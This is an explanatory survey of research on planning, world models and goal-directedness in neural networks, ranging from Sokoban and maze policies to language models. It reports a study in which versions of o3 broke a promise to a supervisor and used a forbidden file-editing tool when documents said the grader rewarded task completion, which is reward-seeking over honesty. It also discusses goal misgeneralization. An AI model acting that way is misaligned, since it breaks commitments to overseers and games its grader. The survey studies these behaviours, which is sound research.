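The best evidence that a network has learned to search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error. Its programmers gave it neither a model of the rules nor a search procedure. The network is recurrent, so it keeps internal activations from one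 step to the next, and it updates them three times before each move.

Bush and colleagues require a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained probes to read from the network whether it would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed routes from the boxes to the targets. The arrows became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before its first move.

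To test whether the network acts on these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the activations to favour the long one. Changes in the last layer made the network take the longer path in 98.8% of trials and push a box the longer way in 80.6%. Random changes of the same size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker. It consists of examples in which the arrows first follow an obvious route, then switch to another because the first is blocked.

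Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explain how this could happen in a similar network. They found groups of activations, called path channels, that each represent movement in particular directions. A high value on a square in the "right" channel for boxes means the network will push a box right from there. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

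The network's weights extend each route a little at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, so they have to encode where a push in each direction takes a box, which is part of a model of the game. Walls produce negative values, and the same weights carry these values back along a blocked route, which erases it. When two routes leave the same square in different directions, the one with the higher value suppresses the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

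The network settles on the shorter of two routes without measuring either one, because the shorter route is completed first. Suppose one route is 4 squares long and another is 8, and each grows by one square from both ends at every update. The short route is complete after two updates. The long one needs four, and by then the short route may already have suppressed it. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the network take the longer of two routes.

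Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a term from Hubinger and colleagues for a trained system that is itself an optimizer. The case that it searches is strong, since it builds alternative routes internally and keeps one before moving a box. It is less clear that the network explicitly represents an objective. The training reward included a penalty for every step, but the path channels do not represent a route's length. The closest thing the network has to a score is the values in these channels, which Taufeeque and colleagues compare to estimates of how good each move is.

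This procedure can be accurately described as a collection of heuristics, such as "extend the route by one square" and "erase it if it hits a wall", but conventional search programs also consist of simple steps. The heuristics would be a rival explanation only if they produced the moves without any routes, and editing the routes changes the moves. The procedure is also fairly general. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, a network trained on boards 10 squares wide solved a level 40 squares wide.

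### Planning a rhyme

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it writes out several approaches to a problem and compares them before answering, it is searching in readable text, although that text does not always reflect what determined the answer. It is harder to tell whether a model also plans in its activations.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead when it writes verse. As Hanna and Ameisen describe the work, the model received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Activations that represent "rabbit" affected both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. When the researchers changed those activations, the model ended the line with a different word and changed the earlier words to suit it.

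Hanna and Ameisen turned this into a definition with two conditions. A model plans forwards if a representation of a later word causes it to write that word. It plans backwards if the same representation also causes it to write earlier words that prepare for the later one. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. The smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Switching off the activations for the planned word made the models worse at choosing the right article. Multiplying those activations by five in cases where a model had failed made its choices much better.

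The evidence for planning was weaker in couplets. Hanna and Ameisen changed the activations at the end of the first line to represent a different rhyme, and the larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the rhyme did not lead up to it any better than the words the models would have written without the change. The models usually wrote most of the second line with little planning and retrieved the rhyming sound only near the end.

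*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) gives a clear example of information that a model contains but does not use. In the largest model tested from each of three families, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which relied on the last word of the first line throughout.

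Both papers tested fairly small models, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increases with size, so neither paper establishes a limit on what language models can do. Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning doesn't require a model to consider more than one word. A model that settled on "rabbit" at once and built a line towards it would be planning by their definition, but with only one candidate, this would be a reaction in Sourbut's terms.

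### Recovering a world model from behaviour

All of these experiments require access to a network's activations and a good guess about what to look for. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that behaviour alone can sometimes reveal a world model. They define a world model as an estimate of how likely each state is to come next, given the current state and action.

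Their theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that each can be reached from every other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent observes the state fully and does not act at random. It also accepts many different goals, each consisting of up to *n* subgoals in order, or of a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. An observer can then use the agent's choices to calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

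|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If *P* is 0.7 and *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.22 when *n* is 11 and 0.07 when *n* is 101. An agent that can handle longer sequences of subgoals must therefore have a more accurate model.

In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose a robot has to press an unreliable button ten times, and each press has a 70% chance of lighting a lamp. Before pressing, the robot steps left to bet that the lamp will light at most *r* times, or right to bet that it will light more than *r* times. It can't influence the lamp, so it should bet on the more likely result. When *r* is 6, it should step right, because the lamp has a 65% chance of lighting more than six times. When *r* is 7, it should step left, because the lamp has a 62% chance of lighting at most seven times. An observer who sees the robot switch from right to left between 6 and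 7 can calculate that the button works between about 65% and 74% of the time. With a hundred presses, the range would be about one percentage point wide.

Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem proves the policy contains a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and every history would meet the theorem's conditions without any search. The theorem therefore supports only the first part of the requirement for a model and search.

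### Why the theorem does not apply to a bacterium

The theorem does not cover agents whose goals all concern only the next step. Suppose a robot only ever has to light a lamp with its next press, and can choose between two buttons. It should press the first whether the buttons' chances of lighting it are 60% and 50% or 99% and 1%, so its choice reveals very little about the probabilities. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect policy for such an agent need not contain enough information to put any useful limit on these probabilities.

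*E. coli* also fails other assumptions of the theorem, since it tumbles at random and senses only a few chemicals, but these are not the reason the theorem doesn't require it to have a model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act randomly and observe only part of their surroundings. Random agents must achieve more than half of the best possible success rate, and the resulting estimate is less accurate. The paper also shows that the agent has to be capable of far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

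More importantly, the bacterium does not pursue varied goals with several stages. It may take ten minutes to move a millimetre up a gradient, but at each moment it only has to detect whether conditions are improving. Experimenters cannot instruct it to visit a source of aspartate, return to where it started and then find ribose. They can give it a new target by replacing a receptor, but it then follows the same rule for running and tumbling, so they can learn little from its behaviour about what a sequence of movements would achieve.

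*E. coli* could still have a world model, but its success at chemotaxis gives no reason to expect one. John Wentworth's theorem about regulators led to the same conclusion.

### The same question for every case

The search criterion can be put as one question: does the system represent several options and compare them before it acts?

| Case | Represents options before acting | Compares them | Acts on the result |
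|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble | No | No | No |
| *E. coli* | No; it tries headings by swimming | Only by swimming along one after another | Yes; it runs for longer when conditions improve |
| Leela's network | Yes, in difficult positions | Probably, when two lines are about equally good | Often, but later layers can overrule it |
| Sokoban network | Yes, as routes across the board | Yes; one route suppresses another | Yes |
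| Qwen-3 14B | Yes, at least one later word | Hanna and Ameisen did not test this | Yes for "a" and "an"; little sign of it in couplets |

Whether a bacterium performs search depends more on whether swimming along a heading counts as evaluating that heading than on any doubt about how chemotaxis works. With neural networks, the mechanism is also in doubt, because a language model has far more places where a plan could be, and researchers may not recognize its form.

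Plans are unusually easy to look for in chess and Sokoban, because they consist of moves between known squares. Jenner and colleagues could guess that Leela would store information about a future move on the square where it lands. It is much less obvious where a network would store a plan to win an argument or run a company. In such cases, finding a plan can be convincing, but failing to find one is weak evidence that there isn't one.

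It also seems better to apply the criterion to particular decisions than to a whole network. Jenner and colleagues chose difficult positions because they did not expect Leela to always look ahead, and Hanna and Ameisen found that a single model could plan for "an accountant" but hardly plan at all for a couplet. The choice makes little difference for the bubble and the bacterium, since a bubble always rises in the same way and *E. coli* follows every gradient by much the same rule.

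## Robustness, changeable goals and learning in neural networks

An observer can apply the behavioural, learning and observer-based definitions of agency to a neural network without first finding a plan inside it. The results differ between an image classifier, a game-playing network with fixed weights, and a language model that takes many steps to finish a task.

An image classifier is not an optimizing system as *The ground of optimization* defines the term. It passes a photograph through its layers once and outputs a label, so if someone corrupts an activation and the label comes out wrong, the network has no later step to correct it. Training the classifier does meet that definition, because engineers can start from many different sets of random weights and still get a network that labels most photographs correctly. If someone moderately disturbs the weights partway through, further training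 repairs the damage.

A game-playing network can correct its course after every move because it sees the new state of the game. If someone moves a maze player to another corridor, it can find its way from there. Flint gives the similar example of a self-driving car, which recovers if someone moves it along the road but not if someone alters the memory that holds critical parts of its code.

### Moving the cheese inside a network

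Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tested how easily such a network can be given a new target. Their network had 3.5 million weights and guided a mouse through random mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right-hand corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner instead.

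The researchers looked at about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the mouse had to choose whether to head for the cheese. A formula based on three distances predicted its choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps between them.

The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, activations were high where the cheese was. When the researchers replaced these 11 channels with copies from a maze that had its cheese elsewhere, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of mazes. It changed in only 11% when the copies came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Finally, the researchers raised just one of the 32,768 activations,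 at a point on the map with no cheese, and the mouse often went there.

This comes close to Flint's retargetability, but the edits directed the mouse less reliably than moving the cheese did, probably because the network has other cheese-tracking parts that Mini and colleagues did not find. They measured the typical probability that the mouse would take each step of the direct route to the new target. In mazes 13 squares wide, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. The mouse was also harder to direct to targets far from its usual route to the corner. The reversed *E. coli* receptor also worked less well than the original, but it stays reversed, whereas the researchers had to repeat their edit for every move.

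### Competent pursuit of the wrong target

The maze network comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). Goal misgeneralization occurs when a network keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. The paper's main example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network generally ignored it and ran on to the end.

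Under Flint's definition, the network was always an optimizing system, and the mistake was to describe its target as the coin. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted every training level, so nothing in training separated them. The bubble in the overturned bottle raised the same problem.

Different parts of a network can favour different targets. During training, one output of the CoinRun network chose moves and another estimated future reward. The estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. Langosco and colleagues then let the player pass through this wall. If the moves had followed the estimates, the player would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. Instead, it went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall.

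Langosco and colleagues also applied Orseau and colleagues' method for comparing agents and devices to simulated paths through a grid. The method gave a path to the goal's former location a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, the same as a path to the actual goal. A player that had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere got 0.07. The method therefore distinguishes competent pursuit of the wrong goal from incompetence, which a measure based only on the intended reward cannot do.

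More varied training reduces the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the CoinRun network's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a network trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. But such cases can be too rare to help. If one level in a thousand has its coin away from the end, a network that always runs to the end loses at most 0.1% of the average reward, so training does little to correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes minimizing the largest shortfall in any level instead of maximizing the average reward. The shortfall in the one unusual level then counts in full, however rare that level is. The paper proves that a network that nearly meets this objective avoids goal misgeneralization.

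The unintended goals are also fairly orderly. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 networks to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. Some networks had one target and others had two in succession. The researchers then offered each network all 276 pairs of 24 objects, 100 times per pair, and gave each object a score. In their model, the probability of choosing A over B is

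P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where *a* and *b* are the scores, so a lead of 1 gives a probability of 73%. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the rest, although nothing in training required consistent choices between unfamiliar objects.

The networks often kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second, so a network's latest reward is not enough to predict what it will pursue. Shape generally influenced their preferences more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in one experiment, where a network trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

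### Fixed weights and a growing record

The CoinRun network cannot learn from missing the coin, because its weights are fixed and it has no memory of earlier levels. In this respect it resembles *E. coli*. The resemblance is weaker on Fred Dretske's view, because the network's own actions and rewards shaped its weights during training, whereas a bacterium inherits its policy.

A language model with fixed weights can implement a reinforcement learning algorithm, because its input can include a record of its earlier attempts and the rewards they earned. This is called in-context reinforcement learning. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) points out that a reinforcement learning algorithm is a rule that turns a history into probabilities for the next action.

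Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Is Enough* that language models already do this. They gave a model a task, scored its answer, and added the answer and score to its next prompt. Over repeated attempts, models improved at arithmetic puzzles, creative writing and simulated science experiments. They also report that performance fell when they left out the scores, as expected if the models were learning from them.

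More extensive tests of the rewards suggest the opposite. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave a model its earlier attempts with true rewards, random rewards, no rewards, or rewards reversed so that the worst attempts appeared best. The model improved by similar amounts in all four conditions on two sets of programming problems and a simulated science environment. On the programming problems, it did slightly worse with reversed rewards than in the other conditions, but still far better than without any record of its earlier attempts.

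They then tested six models with fixed sets of five earlier attempts, in 360 combinations of model and programming problem.

| Result with true rewards | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No better than having no record | 213 | 59.2% |
| Better than no record, but no better than with random or reversed rewards | 133 | 36.9% |
| Better than no record and than both kinds of false reward | 14 | 3.9% |

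This classification may understate the effect of rewards because it counts ties against them, putting any problem that a model solves equally well with any rewards in the second row. But a separate test also found only a small effect. When one model wasn't shown a record of ten earlier attempts, 16.3% of its programs happened to match one of them. Showing it those attempts without rewards raised this to 34.3%. Adding the true rewards made the model repeat the best attempt more often (3.0% of the time instead of 1.8%) and the worst one less often (2.5% instead of 3.1%).

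Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from seeing examples, whether or not they succeeded. That is a change due to experience, but it is not learning from consequences. The six models were small or mid-range, so stronger ones may use rewards better. Rewards can also matter more in simpler tasks. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) found that models could learn to classify text from rewards, even when the labels were abstract and gave no clue through their meanings. Those rewards came immediately after each answer, though, so the models did not have to work out which of several earlier actions had earned them.

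### A devaluation test for language models

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for language models that resembles outcome devaluation, an experiment in which a food is made unappealing to a rat before the rat regains access to the lever that delivered it. The test is meant to show whether a model does what its users or developers want or what will be rewarded by the grader, the automatic process that scores it in training. The two usually coincide, so ordinary behaviour does not distinguish them.

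They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted, so the copies could not imitate an AI model they had read about. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its programming task only by breaking that promise.

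The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The odds of breaking the promise were therefore about 68 times as high for the late version when it read that the grader rewarded finishing the task, but only about twice as high for the early one.

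One possible explanation is that later versions absorb documents better in general. In tests of programming style, however, the late versions responded more to the grader's preferences, while conflicts between other parties, such as users and European law, changed the results much less. Højmark and colleagues also trained three versions of another model to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. Their method mostly identified which version was trained to please whom, but in three of four sets of tasks it wrongly found that the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader.

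The experiment meets the strict requirement of the deferred reward test. The model changed its strategy before receiving any reward for the new one, so it must have combined information from the documents with what it could do in the task. Long training made some rats less sensitive to the food's value, whereas training made the model, o3, more sensitive to the grader's preferences.

But the documents changed which action the grader would reward, not how much its approval was worth, which is more like moving the rat's food than making it unappetizing. A closer match to devaluation would leave the grader's preferences alone and train one copy of the model on documents explaining that nobody uses the grader's scores any more. If that copy still favoured the grader as much as before, its behaviour would look more like habit. Also, the rat learned about the food by eating it, whereas the researchers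 changed the model's weights, so the test does not show that a model with fixed weights can learn a new reward for itself.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Observers can also measure how well a goal predicts a network's behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, do this by comparing the goal's predictions with random guessing. They assume that a system with a given goal chooses better actions more often, to a degree set by a number *β*. If there are *n* possible actions, the score for a single decision is

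score = max over β of E[ln P_β(action)] + ln n

where *P_β* is the probability that the goal gives to the action the system actually takes, and E is the average over its behaviour. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best *β* also predicts 80%, so the score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + ln 2, or about 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

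This measure treats classifiers very differently from Flint's account. If the goal is to give the correct label, a perfect classifier with 1,000 labels scores ln 1,000, or about 6.9, which is ten times the perfect mouse's score. The choice of goal also matters. On the training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" would predict the CoinRun network's moves equally well. Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score if its goal can be its own exact actions, much as in the framework of McGregor and colleagues. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it writes would tell us little.

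*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* adds that the method assumes a single agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other does, and the amount of calculation can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Language models that work with people and other AI systems raise the same difficulty.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask instead how fully a model uses its abilities. Their measure is

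goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after measuring the blocks with an unreliable ruler. A model that built a 16.5 cm tower would score 0.75 if random choices gave 15 cm and full use of its abilities would give 17 cm. The researchers estimated a model's full ability by testing it on each part of the task separately.

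Most of the eight models scored below 1 on some tasks. They all measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but then took only one per block. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The researchers measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, so a low score might also reflect another goal, such as keeping answers short.

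*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined behavioural tests with probes of a model's activations. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, moved through a grid towards a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

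The probes recovered a rough map of the grid from the activations, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. This helps to distinguish a model that pursues the wrong goal from one that is wrong about where the goal is, since the two can behave identically.

### Weights, running models and tools

For a classifier or a CoinRun player, it is fairly clear what the system is. With a language model, "system" could mean the stored weights, the running model with its current context, or the model together with its tools and saved notes. The weights alone are a file and do nothing. A running model that writes a faulty program may never detect the fault. If it can also run tests and edit files, it can find and fix the fault, and even restore code that someone deletes. Flint's definition might therefore exclude the model alone but include the model with its tools, even though the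 weights are the same.

Whether a system counts as learning can change in the same way. *TextualRL* (2026) describes a procedure that compares a model's attempts at the same tasks, uses the rewards to propose changes to the text in the model's context, and keeps changes that pass a further test. The weights stay fixed, so the model on its own learns nothing lasting. But the model together with this procedure does learn from rewards, and the improved text remains after the rewards stop.

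| Criterion | Image classifier | Game player with fixed weights | Language model acting over many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust movement towards a target | No, unless the system includes training | Yes, together with the game | Depends on whether the system includes tools that reveal errors |
| Retargetability | No target to change | Partly, as in the maze network | Yes, usually by changing the prompt |
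| Learning from deferred reward | No | Only during training | Weak evidence for the running model; stronger if the system includes a procedure that revises its context |
| Score for goal-directedness | High if the goal is correct labelling | High for any goal that fits the situations in the test | Depends on which goal and actions the observer measures |

Changing the prompt is an easy way to retarget a language model, but an observer could also say that the target was always to follow the prompt. MacDermott and colleagues include the instruction among the variables that define the goal, so a model that builds a tall or short tower as instructed has one goal throughout. That description suits someone who wants to know whether the model follows instructions, but someone watching it build a particular tower will find it more useful to know which instruction it received.
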